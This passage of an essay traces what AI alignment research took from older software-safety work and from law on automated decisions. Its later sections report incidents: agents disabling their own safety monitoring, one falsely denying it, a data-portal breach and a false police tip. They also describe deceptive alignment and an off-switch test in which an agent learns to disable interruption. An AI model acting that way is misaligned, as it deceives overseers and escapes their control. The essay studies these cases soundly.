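A similar rule could have protected the patient who was allergic to penicillin: IF a drug can cause a severe allergic reaction, THEN do not recommend it until someone has checked the patient's history for one. Because this rule covers any such drug, it would work even if the knowledge engineer had forgotten to ask about allergies when writing the penicillin rules, and it could protect patients from the same omission in hundreds of other rules.

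The rule still needs a list of drugs that cause severe reactions, and penicillin has to be on it. It also depends on the same records as the rest of the program, so a wrong entry in the patient's chart would cause errors in both. The Therac-20's interlocks were more independent, because they measured what the machine was doing. The list of drugs can also be too long. Many drugs cause a severe reaction in somebody, and doctors will learn to ignore a program that stops to warn about all of them.

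ELEKTRA controlled real trains. Fox's medical rules went into research prototypes and a formal language for describing safe treatment, but his group does not seem to have run a trial showing that separate safety rules prevented injuries.

### An agent that should not delete files

Fox's programs still left the final decision to a doctor, but Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni at the University of Washington were working on "softbots", software agents that carried out commands on a computer by themselves. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. The paper is about how an agent could avoid causing harm while obeying an order.

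"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)", a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, gives the example of a user who tells a softbot, or software agent, to reduce disk use below 90%. The softbot succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a full measure of how good or bad each outcome was, but finding the best plan might mean examining every possible plan. They proposed two simpler kinds of instruction instead.

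A *dont-disturb* condition forbids the agent to make a given statement false at any point. To protect files without a backup, the user writes:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", so for every file *f*, either a copy is on tape or the file still exists. If *W*₀ is the state of the world at the start and *W*ⱼ its state after action *j*, the agent must ensure that

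if the statement is true of *f* in *W*₀, it is also true of *f* in every *W*ⱼ.

Suppose the softbot considers deleting a document called paper.tex.

| State | File exists | Copy on tape | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Yes | No | Met |
| After deleting it immediately | No | No | Broken |
| After copying it to tape | Yes | Yes | Met |
| After copying and then deleting it | No | Yes | Met |

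Before it adds the deletion to its plan, the softbot's planning program checks whether the deletion could break a condition. If so, it has four options:

1. Disavow the harm, if the harmful effect was already true at the start. This fails because paper.tex exists.
2. Confront it, if the action does harm only in some circumstances, by preventing those circumstances. This fails because deletion always removes the file.
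3. Evade it, by making something else true that keeps the condition satisfied. Copying the file to tape does this.
4. Refuse the action and look for another plan.

The softbot therefore copies the file first or leaves it alone. If no safe plan would free enough space, it must refuse the user's order.

A *restore* condition is weaker than *dont-disturb*. The agent may violate it while working but should satisfy it again by the end, unless the user's order makes that impossible. For instance, a softbot can uncompress old mail files to search them, then compress them again. Weld and Etzioni ranked the instructions so that *dont-disturb* overrides the user's order, which overrides *restore*.

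The definitions require the agent only to avoid adding to the damage. If a private file is already readable by everyone, an agent told to keep such files private does not have to fix it. Weld and Etzioni chose this deliberately so that no set of *dont-disturb* conditions could contradict itself, since an agent that changes nothing always satisfies them all.

The method relies on strong assumptions. The agent must know everything relevant about the starting state, its actions must have fully predictable effects, and nothing else can change the world while it works. The file example shows why the last assumption matters. If a user saves a new document after the softbot has started, that document neither existed nor had a copy on tape in *W*₀. The condition was false for it at the start, so it gives the document no protection. Smith's objection also applies, because a faulty tape drive could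 leave the softbot with a record of a backup that does not exist.

Weld and Etzioni worked out how to add both conditions to an existing type of planning program and showed that each check was fast. They reported that cleaning up caused no difficulty in the cases they examined, but did not report a trial with users. They called the paper "a call to arms" and left open how it related to Leveson's work on software safety. Alignment researchers later took up the problem under the name "side effects".

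Weld and Etzioni mostly left for later the other half of Asimov's law, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. An agent could apply *dont-disturb* conditions to its user's actions as well as its own, but it would not know what the user was trying to do. It might tidy up while the user was still working, or neglect its orders while it searched for dangers it could prevent. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying.

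## What AI safety inherited, rediscovered and ignored

Weld and Etzioni's softbot paper is one of the few works from this period that AI safety researchers later cited regularly. Many of those researchers work on alignment, the aim of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Their field grew quickly from about 2015, more than twenty years after Leveson and Turner published their account of the Therac-25. Each older idea can get one of three verdicts:

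- Inherited: later researchers cite the older work or use a method it named, or the same people or institutions carried the idea forward.
- Rediscovered: later researchers reached the same idea without any such link.
- Ignored: the older writers treated something as an open question, and later work has no serious counterpart.

### Six reference lists

If alignment researchers drew on the older debates, the papers that shaped their field should cite them. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) laid out the programme behind an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five kinds of accident that machine-learning researchers could already study. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned several such problems into small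 test games. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training systems on a model of what users want. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens if a system acquires its own goals during training. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised and extended the list in *Concrete Problems*.

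| Work | Cites Weld and Etzioni | Cites Leveson | Cites Nissenbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Amodei and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | Yes | No | No |
| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* | Yes | No | No |
| Hubinger and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

None of the six cites the work on expert-system safety and liability by Fox, Hyman or Mortimer. The only citation of Leveson is to her 2012 book, for an estimate that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development.

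Missing citations do not prove that the researchers were unaware of the older work. Russell had described the expert-system boom in his textbook, and people absorb ideas from colleagues without recording the source.

### Side effects

Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its instructions don't cover vases. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases but cannot list everything else the robot might damage.

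One general remedy is to penalise any change to the world. The simplest version measures the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state, *s*ᵢ, and the state at the start, *s*₀. Suppose a softbot has to free some disk space, and the user saves five new files while it works. If the distance is the number of files that differ, the penalties are:

| What the softbot does | Compared with the start | Compared with a world where it did nothing |
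|---|---|---|
| Deletes one old file and leaves the new ones | 6 | 1 |
| Deletes the old file and all five new ones | 1 | 6 |

The first measure gives the softbot a reason to destroy the user's new work. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had stayed passive. But "passive" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

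Weld and Etzioni had avoided this difficulty by assuming that nothing else changes while the agent works. Their conditions protect only what the user thinks to list. A general penalty on change would remove the need for a list and would be an advance if someone could define it well.

The side-effects game in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests whether an agent avoids damage that its reward does not penalize. A box blocks the short route to a goal, and pushing it straight ahead leaves it permanently stuck in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a version in which this careless route earns 45 points and a careful detour earns 43, but a hidden penalty of 10 lowers the careless route's true score to 35. An agent that sees only the visible points therefore does better by trapping the box. Both learning algorithms tested in the 2017 paper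 ignored whether they could move the box back.

Researchers now give these games to language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), the prompts contain the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but don't mention goals, rewards or safety. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* adds office versions, including a database migration, that are roughly similar to the problem Weld and Etzioni started with.

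The citations suggest that AI safety inherited the idea of limiting side effects only in small part from Weld and Etzioni's softbot paper. Amodei and colleagues trace the problem to a 2012 piece by Stuart Armstrong about agents with reduced impact, and they mention the softbot paper only near the end, among other calls for safety research. It looks more like a predecessor they acknowledged than their starting point.

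### Systems that meet the wrong specification

Russell and colleagues separate verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). A proof about an agent, they explain, has the form

if the environment satisfies assumptions *φ*, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements *ψ*.

A proof that a program is correct can mislead people in two ways. Its assumptions may be false, as they were when the early-warning radar at Thule picked up the moon. Or the requirements may be wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible can keep emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. This meets the requirement, much as 1 × 14 met the requirement to factor 14 in Smith's example.

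Smith made this argument in 1985, but none of the six papers cites him. The idea most likely reached alignment researchers through software engineers, who had long complained that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code. By the citation test, alignment researchers rediscovered the point. They also gave it more weight than Smith could have, because an agent that searches hard for a high score is more likely to find a loophole than a program that follows fixed steps.

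### Hazard analysis for learned systems

Leveson's closest followers work mostly outside the group that wrote the founding alignment papers. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's 2012 book to AI, starting with her distinction between reliability and safety. Dobbe objects that Amodei and colleagues concentrate on the model and its objective, and say too little about the people and organisations that use it.

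Leveson's later work treats safety as a problem of control, and a controller can be a program, a person or an institution. It needs four things, which the antibiotic program with no allergy question illustrates:

| Condition | What the controller needs | The antibiotic program |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Objectives and safety limits | Aims to treat the infection, with no limit on drugs the patient cannot tolerate |
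| Action | A way to affect events | Recommends a drug, which the physician prescribes |
| Observability | A way to learn the state of affairs | Never asks about allergies |
| Model | A picture of how the process works | Covers infections and kidneys but not drug reactions |

The analysis also covers the physician, who had the chart but did not read it. A hospital could therefore prevent the injury by changing the program, the physician's routine or the pharmacy's checks.

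Dobbe's own example is a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. The car, on Autopilot, drove into a truck crossing the highway. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the truck's white side against a bright sky. The National Transportation Safety Board found that both drivers had made errors, but also that Autopilot's design let the Tesla driver stop paying attention for long periods and that the system could not recognise a crossing truck. An investigator who considers only the driver's inattention would tell drivers to watch the road. Dobbe's approach would also limit where the system may operate and how long it may run without a response from the driver.

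In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which first circulated in 2020, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched three of the 2016 problems with real cases and asked what the technical definitions left out. According to Dobbe, they concluded that people should expect models to fail and examine the safeguards around them. Leveson and Turner had recommended much the same for the Therac-25.

Researchers have since applied these methods to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes that developers adopt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Leveson developed. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and map who controls what. They then ask how each control action could lead to a loss. Consider an order to halt an AI agent:

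- Nobody gives the order, because nobody has noticed the problem.
- Someone halts the wrong job, and a service that depends on it fails.
- The order comes after the agent has already done the damage.
- Staff restart the agent before they understand what it did.

The proposal makes a good case that developers need more systematic methods, and it discusses the costs and objections. But it works through only one threat, so it cannot show that STPA would have found dangers the companies missed. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) welcomes the International AI Safety Report's mention of system safety but argues that work in the field still focuses too narrowly on technical components.

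Hazard analysis is the clearest case of inheritance, since these writers name both Leveson and her method. But they adopted it mostly as critics of mainstream AI safety research.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice developed in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. Operators identify the dangers through a hazard analysis, then argue in the safety case that they have dealt with each one.

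OpenAI has introduced safety cases for its own models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The company trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

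AI safety inherited the name and form of safety cases from safety engineering. The Therac-25 shows how this kind of argument can fail, because AECL's fault tree looked complete but left out programming errors. A reviewer of a safety case for an AI model should therefore first ask which dangers the developer left out.

The halt system resembles the independent shutdown circuit that AECL added after the accidents, but that circuit responded to an excessive pulse automatically. The halt system's 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring program orders the halt. The Tyler overdose lasted less than a second. A 35-second delay may be short enough to stop an agent slowly exploring a network, but an agent can send a damaging command much faster than that.

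### Explanations and trust in advice

MYCIN's builders wanted doctors to be able to ask why the program had reached its conclusion. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) asks how people can understand what complicated machine-learning systems are doing, but the work it cites on this question dates from 2015 and 2016. AI safety rediscovered the idea after the problem had become much harder. MYCIN could display the rules it had used because people had written them, whereas researchers studying a trained model first have to find out what it computes. This field is now called interpretability.

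Language models can also explain themselves in fluent English. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that such explanations were often fabricated, and that a model might give a different one if asked again. MYCIN's explanations, by contrast, were accurate but left out the medical reasons.

Early alignment researchers paid less attention to how people use advice. Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems that only make recommendations typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". The FDA's exemption for advisory programs rested on a similar assumption, despite Bainbridge's warning. By 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues worried that people would defer too much to models. They recommended calibrating models, so that a model is right about 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. Calibration would help a doctor decide when to check a model's advice, but the doctor would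 still need the time and knowledge to check it.

### Who answers for the harm

The alignment agendas contain little about accountability. Of the six papers, the one by Russell and colleagues comes closest to addressing it. They ask how responsibility for autonomous weapons can remain with specific people, and they list liability as a research topic. If self-driving cars halved America's roughly 40,000 annual road deaths, they write, carmakers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. The law articles they cite are from 2014, so they acknowledge no influence from the lawyers who wrote about expert systems in the 1980s. Under professional ethics, they mention recent panels and principles for robotics but not the ACM's codes.

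Nissenbaum's account of the barriers to accountability reached AI governance, the laws, standards and institutions that direct how people build and use AI. She helped bring it there by updating it for machine learning. Cooper and colleagues also connect accountability to robustness testing, which alignment researchers seldom do. To test whether a model is robust, meaning that it behaves as expected in unusual conditions, researchers must first state what they expect of it. An investigator could later use that statement to judge whether the developer had released a model that fell short. Governance researchers inherited the concern with accountability, while the founding alignment papers mostly ignored it.

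### Reporting accidents, then and now

Leveson and Turner wanted manufacturers to investigate and share every report of harm. Incident reporting is not among the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) or the four in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021). Public collections of AI incidents exist, but, like the RISKS Forum, they depend largely on what outsiders happen to notice.

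In 2026 the companies began to disclose many cases. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

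Anthropic had a similar delay after its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". In October the company described this kind of behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

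AECL behaved considerably worse than the AI companies. It told the cancer center in Tyler that it knew of no other overdoses, and its machine went on to kill people. The AI companies published their own accounts within months, and the known effects were small.

But outsiders are now less able to trace a problem to its source. The Therac-25's patients felt the burns, so hospitals knew enough to question the manufacturer. A website's owner may never learn that a strange request came from an AI agent, while the developer may have a record of everything the agent did. Quick disclosure by the developer therefore matters more than it did with a radiation machine, and it also matters to other customers who run the same model. The companies have rediscovered incident reporting, but with delays like those that proved dangerous with the Therac-25.

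### What the older work did not contain

Critics of expert systems worried about missing rules, bad rules and careless users, but they did not have to ask whether a program had learned a goal that nobody gave it. Hubinger and colleagues describe training as a search for a program that scores well on the developer's objective. The resulting program may itself search for ways to reach a goal, and that goal may differ from the developer's yet lead to the same scores in training.

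If a company trains an antibiotic adviser by rewarding recommendations that specialists approve, the adviser might learn either to cure infections or to win approval. Both goals produce the same answers as long as the specialists judge well, so test results cannot show which one it learned. The goals lead to different answers when a wrong answer looks convincing to the specialists.

In 2019, in work they described as speculative, Hubinger and colleagues called a system deceptively aligned if its goal differs from the developer's objective and it knows enough about that objective to look better than it is. Such a system could behave well under test and pursue its own goal later. It might not need to recognise a test to do this. In one toy calculation, a system that cannot tell training from use does best by defecting at random about 61% of the time.

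There is now some evidence of AI agents giving false accounts of themselves. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, so the cases do not establish a hidden goal. They still differ from anything in the Therac-25 record, where the machine's false underdose reading had a physical cause that engineers could trace.

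The older writers also largely assumed that people could switch a machine off. An off-switch game in *AI Safety Gridworlds* shows why an agent might interfere. The agent's route to its goal crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing it, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. In the version whose scores appear in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, an agent that crosses safely earns 42 points, and one that detours to the button earns 38. If a frozen agent earns nothing, an agent that ignores the button averages 21 points. An agent built only to maximize points therefore has reason to press the button, even without fear or a wish to survive. One of the two algorithms in the 2017 tests learned to press it, while the other was indifferent to interruptions.

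Warnings about control existed before computer ethics had a name. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), which Müller quotes, Wiener feared that some people would use machines to increase their control over everyone else. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he also argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is what they really want. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

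Alignment researchers acknowledge Wiener and Good as predecessors. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* cites Wiener's 1960 article, and Russell and colleagues cite Good. Critch and Krueger (2020) also list Good in the further reading on existential risk in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. The field's acknowledged history thus starts with Wiener and Good but includes little from the decades when courts, hospitals and regulators were dealing with actual injuries.

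### Neglect or a real difference?

Dobbe attributes the gap to neglect, writing that aviation and other industries have long relied on lessons that "have yet to be absorbed" in AI research and policy. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) still describes the lessons of sociotechnical disasters as unlearned, and cites Leveson and Turner. The separation between research communities probably also contributed. Prates and colleagues searched the abstracts of papers at two leading AI conferences and found that words connected with ethics peaked at only about 10 matches per thousand papers at one and about 4 at the other.

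Hendrycks and colleagues give a better reason for the gap. Safety methods for electrical and mechanical hardware did not carry over fully to software, and they expect that methods for ordinary software will not carry over to machine learning either. A trained model's behavior depends on numbers that nobody wrote and few can interpret. The model has no separate modules for engineers to inspect one at a time, a short patch cannot remove its errors, and it can acquire abilities its developers did not plan. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise argues that software safety engineering relies on an explicitly programmed control structure, though it accepts that some of the methods still apply.

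Older safety methods that require readable code cannot be applied directly to neural networks. Nobody can trace a software fault tree through billions of learned numbers as Leveson and Harvey traced one through a satellite's control program. MYCIN's WHY command also has no direct equivalent. But Leveson's main advice for the Therac-25 was to design the machine so that no single software error could injure a patient. Following that advice does not require understanding every line of the program, and it becomes more important when nobody can. Independent interlocks, accident reports and clear responsibility for acting on those reports do not require that understanding either.

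Even these need adapting. The Therac-25's software never tried to get around an interlock, but an agent that treats its monitoring as an obstacle might. Safety engineers who work on such agents therefore have to borrow from computer security, which designs defences against an opponent who looks for weaknesses. The difference between learned and written programs explains why alignment researchers needed new methods, but not why their founding papers took so little from the older work on accidents and accountability.

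| Idea | Older source | Modern form | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on side effects | Weld and Etzioni | Impact penalties and test games | Inherited by citation, mostly developed separately |
| Limits of proof | Smith | Verification versus validity | Rediscovered |
| Hazard analysis | Leveson | STPA for frontier AI | Inherited, mainly by critics |
| Safety cases | Safety engineering | OpenAI's reviews before use and release | Inherited |
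| Explanation | MYCIN, Clancey and Swartout | Interpretability | Rediscovered |
| Trust in advice | Bainbridge | Calibration | Rediscovered |
| Liability | Mortimer, Cole and Frank | Research on self-driving cars | Rediscovered |
| Accountability | Nissenbaum | The four barriers applied to machine learning | Inherited in governance, mostly ignored in alignment |
| Incident reporting | Leveson and Turner | Company disclosures in 2026 | Rediscovered late |

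## Why so little became binding law

By 2000, there were several detailed proposals for regulating expert systems, including strict liability, hazard analysis and licences for programmers. The United States already had binding rules for software inside medical machines. But a company could still hire unlicensed programmers to write a program that advised doctors and sell it without FDA review, and no court had ruled on such a case.

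No historian seems to have explained why so little of this work became binding law. Müller notes that nobody has written a detailed history of digital ethics, and legal scholars have mostly explained narrower questions, such as why Europe restricts automated decisions and America does not. There are at least seven plausible explanations, and each predicts something about fields where computer rules did become binding.

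| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Too few proven injuries | Binding rules follow a count of victims |
| The expert-system market collapsed before cases arrived | Rules appear once such programs are common again |
| A human professional absorbed the blame | Rules appear where no professional stands between the program and the person it affects |
| Industry organised against regulation | Rules fail where companies oppose them |
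| Agencies lacked money | Rules exist on paper, but nobody enforces them |
| Experts disagreed | Rules wait until specialists agree on a method |
| Restraint was right | Existing law and local oversight keep injuries rare |

### Injuries and the device law of 1976

The shortage of proven injuries seems important, because a count of injuries helped to produce the main American law on medical devices. Leflar (1989) writes in *Public Accountability and Medical Device Regulation* that before 1976 the FDA could act only after a device was on sale, and had to prove that the device was unsafe or misbranded. In 1965 the agency acted against the Diapulse, a heat-generating machine that its seller promoted for over 100 treatments without valid scientific evidence, and it was still seeking injunctions well into the 1970s. In 1970 a government study group reported 10,000 injuries and 751 deaths from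 medical devices over ten years. Congress based much of the 1976 law on the group's proposals.

Nobody produced a comparable figure for expert systems. The number was probably small, since few hospitals used them. Suppose 50 hospitals each ran the antibiotic program 1,000 times a year, and one patient in 10,000 was injured because the program didn't include a question about allergies. That would be five injuries a year. In any given year, about nine in ten hospitals would see none, and the others would probably blame the doctor rather than the program.

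Even the 1976 law changed less than Congress intended. Medium-risk devices were supposed to meet performance standards, but the FDA wrote almost none. It also sent most new devices, including most of the riskiest, through the comparison with older products that AECL used for the Therac-25. A congressional report in 1983 called device regulation the agency's "neglected child". Leflar thought the FDA had broken the law with good intentions, because parts of the law were unworkable and comparing new devices with older ones was efficient. If he was right, money and industry pressure only partly explain the 1987 exemption for advisory programs. The FDA had barely begun to write standards for ordinary equipment, so it had good reason to avoid writing one for the contents of a diagnostic program.

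### France's ban on automated judgement

France banned some automated decisions before they had hurt anyone. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* reported on SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's files on citizens through a single identifier. Its headline translates as "SAFARI, or the hunt for the French", and an official report on the website Vie publique recalls how darkly people then imagined the state's computers. The scandal led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, quotes its main rules on automated judgement:

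- A court may not base a decision that appraises human conduct on automatic processing that describes someone's profile or personality.
- Government bodies and private organisations may not base such a decision *solely* on that processing.
- People may learn and dispute the data and logic behind automatic results that someone uses against them.

A bank could therefore consider a computer's assessment of an applicant if an employee also evaluated the case, but a judge could not use one at all.

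*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the reasons for the ban. The government's bill covered only courts and public authorities, and parliament added private organisations. A 1977 Senate report cited "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", though it accepted that human decisions can also be wrong. The systems it warned about were still a long way off.

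This suggests that binding rules don't need documented victims. Public anger about SAFARI led to a law on government files, and that law included the ban on automated judgement. It also created a regulator, CNIL, which was at work within a year. CNIL's *1er rapport annuel 1978 1980* (1980) begins on 5 December 1978. But the ban would not have covered MYCIN, because choosing an antibiotic does not appraise anyone's conduct.

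### Article 15 and its four conditions

Few countries copied France before the EU's 1995 data protection directive required every member state to have a similar rule. Bygrave lists only Portugal in 1991 and Spain in 1992. Article 15 of the directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, but only if four conditions held, and Bygrave's examples show how easily one of them could fail.

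| Condition | Holds | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| There is a decision | A bank refuses a loan | A program only maps out options |
| It has legal or other significant effects | The applicant cannot borrow | A company sends a sales brochure |
| It rests solely on automated processing | Nobody actively assesses the computer's result | An employee weighs the result and decides |
| The processing evaluates personal aspects | A program analyses someone's payment history | A machine refuses cash because the account is empty |

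Bygrave compared the right to a "house of cards". Even someone who met all four conditions and objected could demand only a critical review of the bank's criteria, and the bank did not have to change them.

The European Commission mentioned expert systems in 1992 when it explained a draft of the rule that became Article 15. It wrote that their results had "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker might give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility. In the same years, the FDA was exempting programs because a person could overrule them. Article 15 dealt poorly with the problem the Commission had identified, because a decision would normally fall outside it if an employee considered the computer's result and then deferred to it.

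Banks and direct marketers had lobbied hard against the Commission's first draft in 1990, and member states disagreed about whether to include a rule on automated decisions at all. The political scientist Abraham Newman gives much of the credit for the directive to national data protection authorities, which could already block transfers of data to countries with weaker laws. That power threatened trade within Europe and gave governments a reason to agree on common rules. The FDA never created similar pressure for new law on advisory programs.

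People seldom used the rule after it became law. A Future of Privacy Forum report found that it had "only scarcely" been enforced before 2018. ComplexDiscovery's *Serving Mankind?* (2022) reprints the report's introduction.

### How the rule gained force

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 also covers automated decisions that do not rely on a personal profile, as Bygrave explains in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. In *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) thought the new article looked stronger but doubted that it would have much practical effect.

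Cases did become more common. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* draws on more than 70 rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents, 19 of them from courts. Their subjects include student grading, the management of platform workers and tax fraud detection. Courts and regulators examined reporting lines and staff training to see whether a person had any real influence on the decision. The Forum's slides, *ADM Case Law* (2022), cite European guidance that token gestures by a person do not count as human involvement. Automated decisions were also spreading, so it is hard to say how much of the increase in cases came from the threat of fines.

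The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 on 7 December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). That was 45 years after the French law. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had assessed her, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

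In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked. The CJEU also called Article 22 of the GDPR a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

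SCHUFA's defence resembled the one that had protected makers of expert systems, who said that their programs only advised. The ruling seriously challenges that argument, but it does not automatically apply to the antibiotic program. A lawyer would have to show that doctors nearly always followed the program's recommendations, and the hospital could answer that a doctor who examines a patient does far more than a bank that reads a score. If Article 22 did apply, the patient's right to express her view might help more than an explanation of the rules, because she could mention her allergy, which no rule in the program covered.

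A second ruling, on 27 February 2025, settled what a company must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) sums up the result as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it". A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests. Covington's *CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision making and trade secrets* predicts that the ruling will influence how courts read Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which requires users of certain AI systems to explain their decisions.

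Other changes have loosened the rule. Lanna (2026) explains in *France* that the GDPR let national legislators permit fully automated decisions that France had forbidden. The process must be fully explained, use no sensitive data and stay under the operator's control. France's Constitutional Council added in 2018 that a public authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without human approval. MYCIN's hand-written rules could pass that test more easily than a system that keeps learning. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) kept the 1978 ban almost unchanged for courts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

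Binding duties can also go unenforced. Since 2016, French law has required public bodies to make their algorithms transparent, but the research group AlgorithmWatch reports that journalists checked three ministries and found that none had complied.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American law let lenders use computers to refuse loans but required them to give reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned credit discrimination based on sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended it to race, age and other grounds, and gave rejected applicants a right to the specific reasons. Under the Federal Reserve's regulation, lenders could not just say that an applicant had failed to reach the qualifying score.

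The regulation's official commentary accepts a simple way of finding the reasons. The lender compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose the pass mark is 150 points:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Time in present job | 10 | 35 | 25 |
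| Past payments | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 150 | 60 |

A lender rejecting a loan application would give, for example, existing debt and time in the job as its main reasons. The applicant could then correct a mistake or pay off a loan before applying again. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands gave doctors similar explanations, but no law entitled patients to see them.

Women's groups pressed for the law after a federal commission heard in 1972 that lenders turned women down or demanded a husband's signature. Congress saw the duty to give reasons as a way to discourage discrimination, since lenders who had to explain a refusal would find it harder to hide a bad motive. Rejected applicants also knew that a lender had turned them down, so they could complain without knowing that a computer was involved.

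Several existing agencies shared enforcement, and applicants could sue for their losses, legal costs and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court ruled that "credit references are insufficient" was not an adequate reason. Lawsuits are a poor measure of the law's effect because lenders routinely send reasons with their refusals. It is harder to tell how often regulators punished lenders for vague or misleading reasons, since no single agency handled all the cases.

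The duty to give reasons does not make a credit program accurate. A lender can honestly report that an applicant has held a job for too short a time, even if time in a job predicts repayment poorly. Congress could require reasons without first deciding what made a scoring system good, so the law was easier to write than a safety standard.

### Certifying aircraft software

Aircraft software needed a safety standard, but specialists had no reliable way to measure the danger. American rules for large airliners require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing be extremely improbable, which the Federal Aviation Administration interprets as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Testing cannot show that software meets this standard, because one computer would have to run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, and even that would be weak evidence.

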